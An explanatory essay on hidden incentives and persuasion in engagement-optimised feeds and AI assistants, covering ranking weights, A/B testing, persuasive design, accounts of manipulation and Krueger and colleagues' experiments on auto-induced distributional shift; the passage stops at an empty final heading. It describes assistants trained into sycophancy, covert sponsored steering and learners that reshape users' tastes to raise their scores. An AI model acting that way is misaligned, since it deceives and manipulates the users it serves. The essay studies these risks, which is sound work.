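# Hidden incentives and persuasion in engagement-optimised technology and AI assistants

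## How engagement optimisation works in feeds and AI assistants

Technology companies use "engagement" to mean recorded use of a product, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing content, design or model behaviour because a prediction or measurement suggests it will raise engagement. Large social media platforms order their feeds this way. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT collect similar records and can also use them to tune their products. Users see the posts or the reply, but not the scores that ranked the posts or the ratings that made one style of reply more likely than another.

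### Attention as the scarce resource

Engagement optimisation rests on an economic idea that Herbert Simon set out in a 1971 essay. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts. Simon observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the resources that information uses therefore come from the recipient, who spends time reading a newspaper as well as money buying it. Simon also proposed a test for new information systems, which is that they lighten the load on people only if they absorb more information than they produce.

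Simon was thinking about how organisations should manage information. The trade in attention is older, and the legal scholar Tim Wu tells its history in *The Attention Merchants*. In 1833 most American newspapers relied on subscribers and cost six cents, a price only the political and business elite could afford, according to a review in The Tyee (2016). Benjamin Day sold the *New York Sun* for a penny, lost money on every copy and made up the gap with advertising. From this, Inside Higher Ed explains, Wu distinguishes between selling content to an audience and selling the audience's attention to somebody else. The publisher's summary, Penguin Random House's *The Attention Merchants*, traces the second model from Day through radio and television to Google and Facebook. The resulting market, in which services compete for people's limited attention and sell access to it, is usually called the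 attention economy. The internet mostly changed how closely these businesses could measure attention, from how many copies of the *Sun* sold to which post in a feed a reader paused on.

James Williams extends the economic argument to ethics. Williams worked at Google for over ten years, won its highest honour for work on advertising products, and later co-founded the Time Well Spent campaign, according to the biography in CRASSH's *Are digital technologies making politics impossible?*. Stanford University's *Manuscript Workshop with James Williams / Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) summarises the thesis that digital technologies favour people's impulses over their intentions and steer them towards goals that may not be their own. *Stand Out of Our Light* argues that the word "distraction" understates the harm, which is to the human will. This philosophical argument gives a reason to look for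 a gap between what people do on a service and what they would want on reflection, but it does not measure the gap.

### How a feed ranks posts

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why companies rank posts by predicted engagement. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether people still use the app next year, but nobody can trace such long-term results back to one post. These goals therefore don't help a program decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. The program can detect within seconds whether a user reacted to each post, so companies use predicted engagement as a stand-in for their long-term goals.

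The software behind a feed first gathers a shortlist of posts. On X, formerly Twitter, it gathers about 1,700 each time a user opens the main feed, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each post. According to Narayanan, this estimate comes down to how similar users engaged with similar posts. It is based mostly on records of past behaviour, which can be extensive. Someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any one person, though useful across millions. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

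Next the software multiplies each predicted chance by a weight, which says how much that reaction is worth, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Then it sorts the posts by score, with adjustments such as spreading out posts by the same author. An invented example with two posts and two reactions shows how much the order depends on the weights. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

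| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 1 | Score if a comment weighs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

With equal weights, post 1 ranks first. With the heavier comment weight, post 2 ranks well ahead, although neither the posts nor the user's likely reactions have changed. The order flips once a comment is worth more than 1.5 likes. The user sees only the order, so they cannot tell whether post 2 came first because of a forecast about them or a decision about how much comments are worth.

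Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, make the same distinction between predictions, which are forecasts, and weights, which are a judgement by the platform. Facebook has used a formula of this type with its own weights, and X published some of its weights in 2023. A reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published a new set in which a reply counts 5.0. Although this cut the reply weight by more than half, the order of posts hardly changed when Li and Gao applied the new weights in their reconstruction of the system (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order). The invented example may help explain why: cutting the comment weight from 15 to 5 would leave post 2 on top, because both values are well above 1.5. Outsiders can therefore learn less from a published weight than it seems unless they also have the predictions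 it multiplies. X still adds the weighted predictions together, so one kind of reaction can make up for the lack of another. For example, a post that nobody is expected to reply to can still rank high if it has enough predicted likes.

Real formulas have more terms. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen reactions that X's model predicts, including likes, replies, time spent looking at a post, blocks, mutes and reports. In its documentation, X (2026) gives the last three negative weights, so a post scores lower if it is likely to make people block its author. Users have to make the effort to give this feedback, but Narayanan welcomed a similar feature of the 2023 formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* because it lets them improve their feeds by telling the system what they dislike.

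The choice of which behaviour to count matters as much as the weights. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and creators responded with misleading or sexualised thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time. Its researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on what people watched rather than on thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching. In economists' terms, they relied on revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) over stated ones (what people say they want). The two can differ, as in Narayanan's example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, then regrets it.

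Engineers decide which changes to keep by A/B testing. They give a changed version of the product to a randomly chosen group of users and leave a comparison group on the old one. Because the groups are random, a difference in behaviour too large to be luck must come from the change. If a million people get a new ranking formula and a million keep the old one, for example, 60.4% of the first group might open the app the next day, against 60.0% of the second. No single user could notice so small an effect, but luck would almost never produce a gap of 4,000 people between groups this large, so the company will probably keep the new formula. The figure would be the same whether people came back because the feed had become more useful or because it had become harder to stop using, and the company can keep the formula without knowing which.

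A/B tests miss some effects of a change, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most are too short to detect when a user decides after six months that the app does them no good, and by then the company has made countless other changes. In a longer test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Even long tests miss effects that also reach the comparison group, so if a ranking change makes public debate worse for everyone, the test shows no difference.

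### Persuasive technology as advice and as evidence

According to Narayanan, the models that rank social media feeds look for patterns in behavioural data and contain very little psychology. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, who work on the interface around the feed: the buttons, badges, notifications and autoplaying videos. This interface is the main subject of the literature on persuasive technology, meaning technology designed to change what people think or do.

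B. J. Fogg, a behavioural scientist at Stanford, founded the study of persuasive technology in the 1990s and called it captology, from "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg's definition of persuasion excluded coercion and deception. This put manipulation (roughly, influence by trickery or pressure) outside the field but did nothing to keep it out of products. In a 2009 paper, Fogg proposed a behaviour model that designers still use, in which a person acts when enough motivation, enough ability and a prompt coincide. More motivation can make up for less ability, and vice versa, so an easy action needs little motivation. For example, a notification that a friend has posted a photo of you is a prompt, curiosity supplies the motivation, and ability is hardly an obstacle because one tap opens the photo. Autoplay removes the need to act, since the next video starts unless the viewer stops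 it.

This is a sensible checklist for designers but a weak scientific theory, because it has no units for motivation or ability. If a user ignores the notification, one can always say afterwards that motivation was too low. Captology did produce experiments, though, and one of them now looks prescient. In 1997 Fogg and the communication researcher Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. Some participants knew that the praise was unrelated to their performance. They still felt better about themselves and the computer than people who got neutral feedback, and about as good as people who believed the praise was sincere. The experiment was small and brief, but its results could have contradicted the claim it tested.

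Nir Eyal, a writer and consultant, applied this thinking in *Hooked* (2014), a manual for building habit-forming products. His hook model is a loop in which a trigger, such as a notification or a moment of boredom, leads to a simple action, such as opening the app. The action brings a variable reward, something pleasant that differs from one visit to the next. Then the user invests something, perhaps a post or a list of people to follow, which makes the product better for that user and sets up the next trigger. Eyal supports this design advice with examples of successful products and findings from psychology. The examples do not show that the loop made those products succeed, since plenty of failed apps also sent notifications and offered surprises.

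The variable reward is the part with the strongest evidence, most of it from animals. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner reported in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) that pigeons peck fast and steadily when food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks. When food arrives after a fixed number, they tend to pause after each reward. Earlier experiments, going back to the 1930s, had found that behaviour rewarded only some of the time also persists longer after the rewards stop. These results replicate well, but applying them to phones is an argument by analogy, though a plausible one. A feed does deliver good posts irregularly, but this can happen without anyone programming it. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts that the software recommends, so mediocre predictions are enough to make the rewards irregular.

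Gambling machines are a closer comparison, because people use them and designers set the odds. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among machine gamblers, casino managers and game designers in Las Vegas. Many of the heaviest players told her that they played not to win but to stay in "the zone", a state of absorption in which they forgot time and their worries. A big win could even be an unwelcome interruption. The industry measured continued play as "time on device", and designers removed whatever might interrupt it, from awkward seating to slow payouts. Unlike Fogg and Eyal, Schüll offers testimony from both players and the industry that a business measured continued use and designed for it. But her study is an ethnography that concentrates on people whose gambling had become a problem, so it cannot show what share of ordinary players respond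 this way, let alone what share of people scrolling a feed.

### How an assistant learns from ratings

A feed selects from posts that other people wrote, but an assistant composes its own replies, so its makers have to shape what it tends to write. They first train a model to continue text, using an enormous collection of writing. Then, in the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. The usual formula for the probability that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, while A is preferred about 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher and about 88% if it is 2 higher. Finally, the assistant writes replies,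 the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started.

The assistant's behaviour then depends on whose approval the reward model's score represents. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained with the help of about forty contractors, who followed written guidelines. A company can tell contractors to check facts and mark down flattery. It can also use user feedback training, which adjusts a model towards responses that users rate highly, for example with a thumbs-up button, or respond to with more use, for example by continuing the conversation. Users far outnumber contractors and know better what they wanted, but they follow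 no guidelines and often ask because they cannot judge the answer themselves. If people favour replies that agree with them even slightly more often than accuracy warrants, the reward model will learn that preference, and training will push the assistant towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

The strength of this effect depends on how much of the training uses ratings. Developers also train on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass its tests, and on written principles that another model applies. They seldom publish the proportions. Engagement can also shape an assistant without ratings. Even if neither of two finished versions was trained for engagement, a company can select for it by running an A/B test and releasing whichever version brings more people back.

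Unlike feeds, assistants respond to users' requests, which should limit these effects. Narayanan points out that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas the user's search term constrains a search engine. A request to fix a spreadsheet constrains an assistant in a similar way, and the user will notice if the spreadsheet stays broken. A request for marriage advice constrains it much less. By Simon's test, an assistant that reads ten pages and returns one good paragraph saves attention. But if its maker measures success by the number of messages, a user who leaves satisfied after that paragraph looks like a worse result than one who stays to ask five more questions.

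### Who pays for the assistant

Companies that run assistants can earn money through Wu's two business models and a third, commissions. Subscribers usually pay a flat monthly fee. Each further message uses computing power that the company must pay for and brings in no revenue, so the company has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. It does want renewals, though, and frequent users probably renew more. Advertising, which ChatGPT has begun to carry, follows the logic of the *Sun*, since more conversation means more places for advertisements. With commissions, the company earns a share when a user buys something through the assistant, so its income depends on whether the user buys and from which seller. This creates a motive for sponsored steering, in which an assistant promotes products that its operator or a third party profits from. One company may use all three models at once, with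 different users.

Edelson's *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* compares feeds to cars, which companies build for different purposes and where the safest choice is not always the most profitable. The comparison also applies to assistants, though knowing how a company makes money only lets outsiders infer what would benefit it. They would need separate evidence to tell whether that incentive influenced the reward model, the assistant's instructions or the choice between two versions.

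### Hidden from the user and hidden from the learner

"Hidden incentive" can mean two different things. One is an incentive hidden from the user, a reward that shapes what a product does but that the person using it cannot see. The comment weight in the two-post example is one such incentive, as is a reward model's score for agreement. An incentive can be hidden in this sense without anyone deliberately concealing it. X published its code voluntarily and said in 2023 that outsiders would be able to work out with reasonable accuracy what users would see. Bekavac and Mayer tested this claim on the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, by starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back to its source. They hit thirteen dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The parts that filter and rank posts were among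 the hardest to inspect. X has since published ranking weights, which gives specialists some of the missing information, but a person scrolling the feed still sees only the order of the posts.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between the incentives a system has and those its training method leads it to find. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but also if its recommendations make users easier to predict, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away people with unusual tastes. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it actually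 behaves that way, which it may fail to do even when the incentive is revealed, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

Hiding an incentive in this second sense can protect users. A recommender trained only on the next click is not rewarded for changing its users, so it has no incentive to learn how. This protection is fragile because it depends on details of training that an engineer might change for unrelated reasons. Krueger and colleagues single out methods in which an outer process compares several learners over a longer period and copies the most successful, because that comparison picks up slow effects that each learner misses. A company does something similar by hand when it runs two recommenders for a month and keeps the one with more return visits, although their study used an automated version. Krueger and colleagues add that training on human feedback can create the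 same incentive, since a system can get better ratings by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

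## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A company's incentives can shape its product without leading it to manipulate anyone. A company that profits from return visits may simply build something worth returning to. Distinguishing such cases from manipulation requires an account of manipulation, and philosophers have not settled on one. They agree more about rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and coercion, which leaves people only one reasonable option, as when a robber demands "your money or your life". Much influence is neither, and philosophers disagree about how much of it counts as manipulation.

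Four invented cases bring out the differences:

- **The labelled advert.** A feed shows an advert for running shoes, marked "Sponsored". It makes no claims and only shows a handsome runner at dawn. The viewer buys the shoes.
- **The known scroll.** Someone uses a feed that never ends. They know that the designers removed the end to keep people scrolling, and they still stay half an hour longer than they meant to.
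- **The true compliment.** A user shows an assistant a short story, and the assistant replies that the dialogue is excellent. It is excellent, but training on user ratings has made the assistant likely to praise almost any story.
- **The silent commission.** An assistant recommends the kettle that best fits a user's needs. Its operator earns a commission on the sale and does not mention it.

### The main accounts

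The account of manipulation that writers on technology cite most is *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This explains why people feel played when they find out, since they thought they understood their own motives. It also explains why software is suited to manipulation, because people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it, and records of their behaviour reveal each person's weaknesses.

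Nagging is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who begs for a phone every evening hides nothing, yet many people would call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that overt guilt-tripping and temptation are usually failed attempts at covert manipulation. That seems right about some guilt trips, but not about the teenager, who never tried to be subtle.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) surveys alternative accounts of manipulation. One is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers almost nothing except subliminal advertising and hypnosis, and would cover those only if they worked as well as people imagine. If bypassing reason means any influence that is not rational, the account also covers frightening pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a date.

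Another family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention to something irrelevant. Iago does all of this to Othello. These accounts fit deception and gaslighting well but nagging badly. A third group describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear to a patient that the doctor will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. Noggle's own Mistake Account, from 2025, tries to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of causing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces people to act against their better judgement. Other philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen, for instance, thinks that cases of manipulation only resemble one another to varying degrees.

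In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers eight definitions that build on one another. The broader ones cover influence that fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Sunstein admits that this is a little too broad, because condescending to people also fails to respect that capacity. Sunstein also treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator, arguing in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the manipulator picks a method without caring whether it shows people good reasons. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

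None of these philosophers discusses exactly the four cases, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure, on the Mistake Account | Disrespect for deliberation | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advert | Only if covert targeting exploits a weakness | Only if the image misleads | No | Mildly | Probably |
| Known scroll | No | No | Yes, if users act against their better judgement | Yes, if users would reject it on reflection | Yes |
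| True compliment | Possibly | About the worth of the praise, not about the story | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Silent commission | No, if it did not affect the advice | Only about the adviser's motives | No | Probably not | No, if the user's needs explain the advice |

### Where they disagree

A "Sponsored" label does not settle whether an advert is manipulative. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose adverts appear only to people suspected of depression, at the hours when they feel worst. An honest label would tell viewers that someone was selling something, but not why the advert had reached them at that moment. Susser and colleagues argue that to neutralise the influence, people need to know who is behind it, what strategy they are using and why. The advert with the runner at dawn involves no such targeting, so they would probably not consider it manipulative. Sunstein is more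 suspicious of advertising that aims at quick, automatic reactions.

The accounts differ most clearly over a user who knows a feed is designed to keep them scrolling and scrolls anyway. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling users about the design ends it, even if they scroll as long as before. On Noggle's account, the knowledge makes no difference if the user judges it better to stop but carries on. This matters for policy because disclosure, one of the cheapest remedies, would end the manipulation on the first view but not on Noggle's. Noggle's view seems more plausible here, since the user's complaint wasn't that they didn't understand the feed.

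A true compliment can still mislead a user about how much evidence it provides. Suppose half of all stories have good dialogue. A candid reader praises 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so praise from that reader raises the chance that the dialogue is good from 50% to about 90%. An assistant that praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones raises it only to 51%. If the dialogue is good, a user who believes the assistant is right about the story but overestimates how much the praise supports that belief. A researcher could not detect this from the conversation alone and would have to show the same assistant a bad story. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that manipulation by true statements is not new. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane, for example, can tell you about real crashes.

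The silent commission shows that an assistant can have a hidden incentive without exerting hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. If the assistant would have recommended the same kettle without the hidden commission, it hasn't steered the user. Some philosophers might disagree, because they hold that concealed intentions are enough to make influence covert. The user may well feel betrayed on finding out, and Sunstein thinks that people who learn of manipulation typically do. But people also resent a concealed conflict of interest that changed nothing, so feeling betrayed doesn't show that they were manipulated. Their complaint about the secrecy is fair even if they weren't.

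### Nudges, hypernudges and dark patterns

Richard Thaler and Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" in 2008 for a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people choose, without removing options or making them much more costly. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the cake. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. Nutrition labels help people think, but the cafeteria layout is plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. They add that its benefits might still justify it.

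Defenders of nudges reply that something has to go at the front of a cafeteria counter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds that passengers in a crowded subway carriage can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Sunstein judges defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, by whether the designer hides nothing and makes it easy to opt out. He is still suspicious of platforms whose default feeds maximise engagement, because many users would choose something else on reflection.

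In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word for nudges that software personalises and keeps updating. Yeung contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either, but the hump stays the same, while the app detects the missed turn and suggests a new route. The designer also receives the data and can use trends across the whole population to adjust what each person sees. A feed that reorders itself after every swipe fits this description. Infinite scroll alone does not, because it works the same way for everyone. Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, partly because one change can reach millions of people at once. But reaching many people does not mean having power over any one of them, and the predictions behind feeds are poor for individuals.

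A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards choices that serve the provider and that they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined the term in 2010 and named individual tricks, such as the "roach motel", a subscription that is much harder to cancel than to start. In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues grouped the tricks into five strategies: nagging, obstructing, sneaking things past the user, distorting the interface to favour one option, and forcing an unrelated action before the user can continue.

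Among dark patterns, sneaking is covert by definition, but nagging and obstruction are often blatant. Someone on hold for forty minutes to cancel a subscription knows that the company is making it hard to leave. Susser and colleagues accept that some dark patterns openly inconvenience people and so do not manipulate them. An audit that counts dark patterns will therefore include some practices that are not hidden influence.

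### Can an algorithm manipulate without intending to?

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator who means to influence someone. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) sets out the natural objection to applying them to software, which is that people who say an algorithm manipulates them may be speaking loosely about the designers and companies behind it. This explanation fits well when a shop puts a fake countdown clock on its website, because somebody decided to fake it.

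Defining manipulation as intentional works less well when nobody chose the design. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whatever raises engagement. It could arrive at a design that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates, but Noggle expects many readers to dislike both answers.

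Carroll and colleagues concentrate on manipulation that designers did not intend. They separate four things that existing definitions conflate, but do not offer a new definition. Their aim is to let researchers examine each one in a system without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

- **Incentive.** As for Krueger and colleagues, this means that influencing people would raise the system's score. In a diagram of causes, there must be a path from the system's action to its score that runs through the person. If today's video changes what a user likes, and tomorrow's score depends on what the user likes, a recommender that maximises the total over both days has an incentive to change the user's tastes.
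- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative message that a system produces once while trying things at random.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
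- **Harm.** One proposal is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. The difficulty is what "without it" means for a feed, which could be a feed in order of time, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

Intent in this sense has observable consequences. Suppose an assistant keeps users talking by ending each reply with a question, and researchers remove the questions. If it starts ending its replies on cliffhangers, it is behaving as though longer conversations were its objective. If its conversations get shorter instead, the questions may have been a habit from its training data. Carroll and colleagues stress that such findings imply nothing about a system's moral status and do not excuse its designers. They also concede that there is no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it should count.

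An ordinary ranking model that predicts the next click would probably fail this test, since it does not plan. For such systems, it seems better to weaken the requirement than to look for intent in the software. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* considers all influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something and recklessness about the means. A company that runs A/B tests on return visits and keeps every winner without asking why people came back has that aim and is reckless in this way. The objection is right that responsibility lies with people, but it doesn't follow that they must have designed the trick.

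### When the word covers too much

People readily call influence manipulative when it works and they dislike the result, and a looser requirement of intent makes this problem worse. The writer Sarah Skwire made this complaint about *Phishing for Phools* (2015), in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulation. She thought they inferred manipulation from purchases they considered foolish, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Similarly, a professor who thinks the short videos in a feed are a waste of time may conclude too quickly that nobody would watch them freely.

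Recent definitions do not clearly separate manipulation from persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence. This description could also cover good teaching and good advertising, since hardly anyone fully understands how these affect them. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, covers fifteen strategies, and its examples include gaining trust through "excessive catering", which leaves whoever applies the label to decide how much catering is excessive.

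Some researchers count every intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to decide which influences are bad. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software's purpose is to change what students believe, and students can agree to that influence or even ask for it.

Narrower claims are a better answer to Skwire. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the accusation of manipulation, such as secrecy, use of a psychological weakness or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, and whether that feature is a problem. These questions can often be answered without deciding whether the influence counts as manipulation. Sunstein's *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) recommends that the law prohibit the most egregious practices first, because a general ban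 risks being vague and too broad. Whether someone made a choice they regret is also partly for that person to judge, rather than an academic.

### What a study has to measure

Philosophers can say what would count as manipulation, but not how often it happens. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, similarly argues that researchers should test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than assume it does. Before researchers can claim that a product manipulated people, they need evidence on whether the influence was covert, how it affected people's choices, and whether people endorse those choices once informed.

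Covertness is hard to measure. Asking people whether an app influenced them encourages them to say yes. Researchers could instead ask users to predict what the app will do, or to explain why it showed them something, and compare the answers with how the app works. Covertness is also only a proxy for manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) predicts that more covertness will mean more manipulation on average, but warns that relying on it can backfire in particular cases. For example, a study that measured only covertness would find nothing wrong with a scrolling feed whose workings users already know.

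To measure how an influence affects people's choices, researchers need a comparison group that was not exposed to it. Finding manipulative tactics in a transcript does not show how much effect they had. Across nine studies with 10,101 people, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A change of belief does not by itself show manipulation, because good arguments also change beliefs.

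It therefore matters whether people endorse the way they are influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier answer is needed because an influence that changes people's preferences may also change what they think of it. For example, someone who has spent a year with a flattering assistant may sincerely approve of flattery.

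An experiment could test whether a hidden commission changes what people buy and how they react when they learn of it. Suppose 1,000 people shop with an assistant that earns a commission on one kettle, and 1,000 use the same assistant without the commission. If 300 people in each group buy that kettle, the commission had no detectable effect on sales, however well the company hid it. If 400 buy it in the commission group and 300 in the other, the commission accounts for roughly 100 sales. The researchers could ask buyers why they think the assistant recommended the kettle, then reveal the commission and offer a free exchange. Some people who would have bought the kettle anyway may return it out of annoyance, so the researchers should ask separately whether buyers still want the kettle and whether they accept how the assistant advised them.

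## What formal models predict

Many researchers study hidden incentives with formal models, in which they set every cause and effect themselves. A model can show that a way of training or rewarding a product would favour changing its users. But how users change is one of the researcher's assumptions, so the model can't show that real people change that way.

### Two ways to predict better

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making its users easier to predict, a possibility Krueger and colleagues set out to test. Predictable users also have commercial value. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) points out that platforms such as Google and Facebook supply business customers with predictions about users whose behaviour the platforms can also modify.

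In an invented example, a feed can get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. The feed shows the user one item a day, either A or B. The user clicks A with probability 0.5 every day. The user clicks B with probability 0.4 on the first day, but seeing B changes the user's tastes, so the probability is 0.7 on every later day.

| Days counted | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
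| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

A learner that counts only today's click picks A, and a learner that counts all ten days picks B. B is already ahead after two days, so a learner that counts only two days also picks B.

Suppose a company trains 100 one-day learners, and a few show B because of a quirk in their starting settings. The company gives each learner 1,000 users and compares total clicks after ten days. Each learner that showed B has about 6,700 clicks and each of the others about 5,000, so the company keeps the ones that showed B. None of the learners was trained on clicks beyond the current day, and the company may not know that anyone's tastes changed.

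In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to show B is present throughout but hidden from a one-day learner on its own. Counting clicks over all ten days reveals the incentive, whether the learner or the company counts them. Even then, a learner wouldn't pursue it if it had tried B too rarely to detect the later clicks.

### Training that finds the slow route

If a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden or the learner was too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", worlds so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals.

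In one test, a program guesses two numbers each round and tries to minimise its squared error. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, so guessing zero for each gives the lowest expected error in that round. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected error by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next.

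An ordinary learner adjusts its guesses to reduce the current error, so it settles on zero and passes the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as learning speed. With large populations, learners often ended up guessing above 0.5. A learner that guesses above 0.5 makes its own next round easier, so it scores well and population-based training copies it.

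In the other test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to ignore future rewards, so it should defect. Population-based training again led many learners to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues saw the same thing even without an outer process, in Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each move's value. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It seldom switched moves, so it mostly cooperated after it had already cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was. Setting a system to ignore future rewards therefore does not guarantee that it will behave that way.

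The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through parallel copies of the world. When a learner gives up points for a later benefit, that benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first learner gains no advantage over its rivals. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced this behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training, though learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and intervals were very short.

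Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation, a news service with several types of user. Showing users an article always made them more interested in its topic. Users also came back more if they liked what they saw and less if they didn't. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. Learners with more than 60% accuracy changed their users more than ordinary learners did, while weaker ones changed them less. The researchers stress that users change "by construction" in the simulation, so the finding is that the training method increased those changes.

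Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran this simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and offered an explanation for the failure. Swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift in users' interests. But the variety of worlds eventually made the learners more accurate, and more accurate learners show people the same topics more often, which causes more drift.

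### Systems that plan to change tastes

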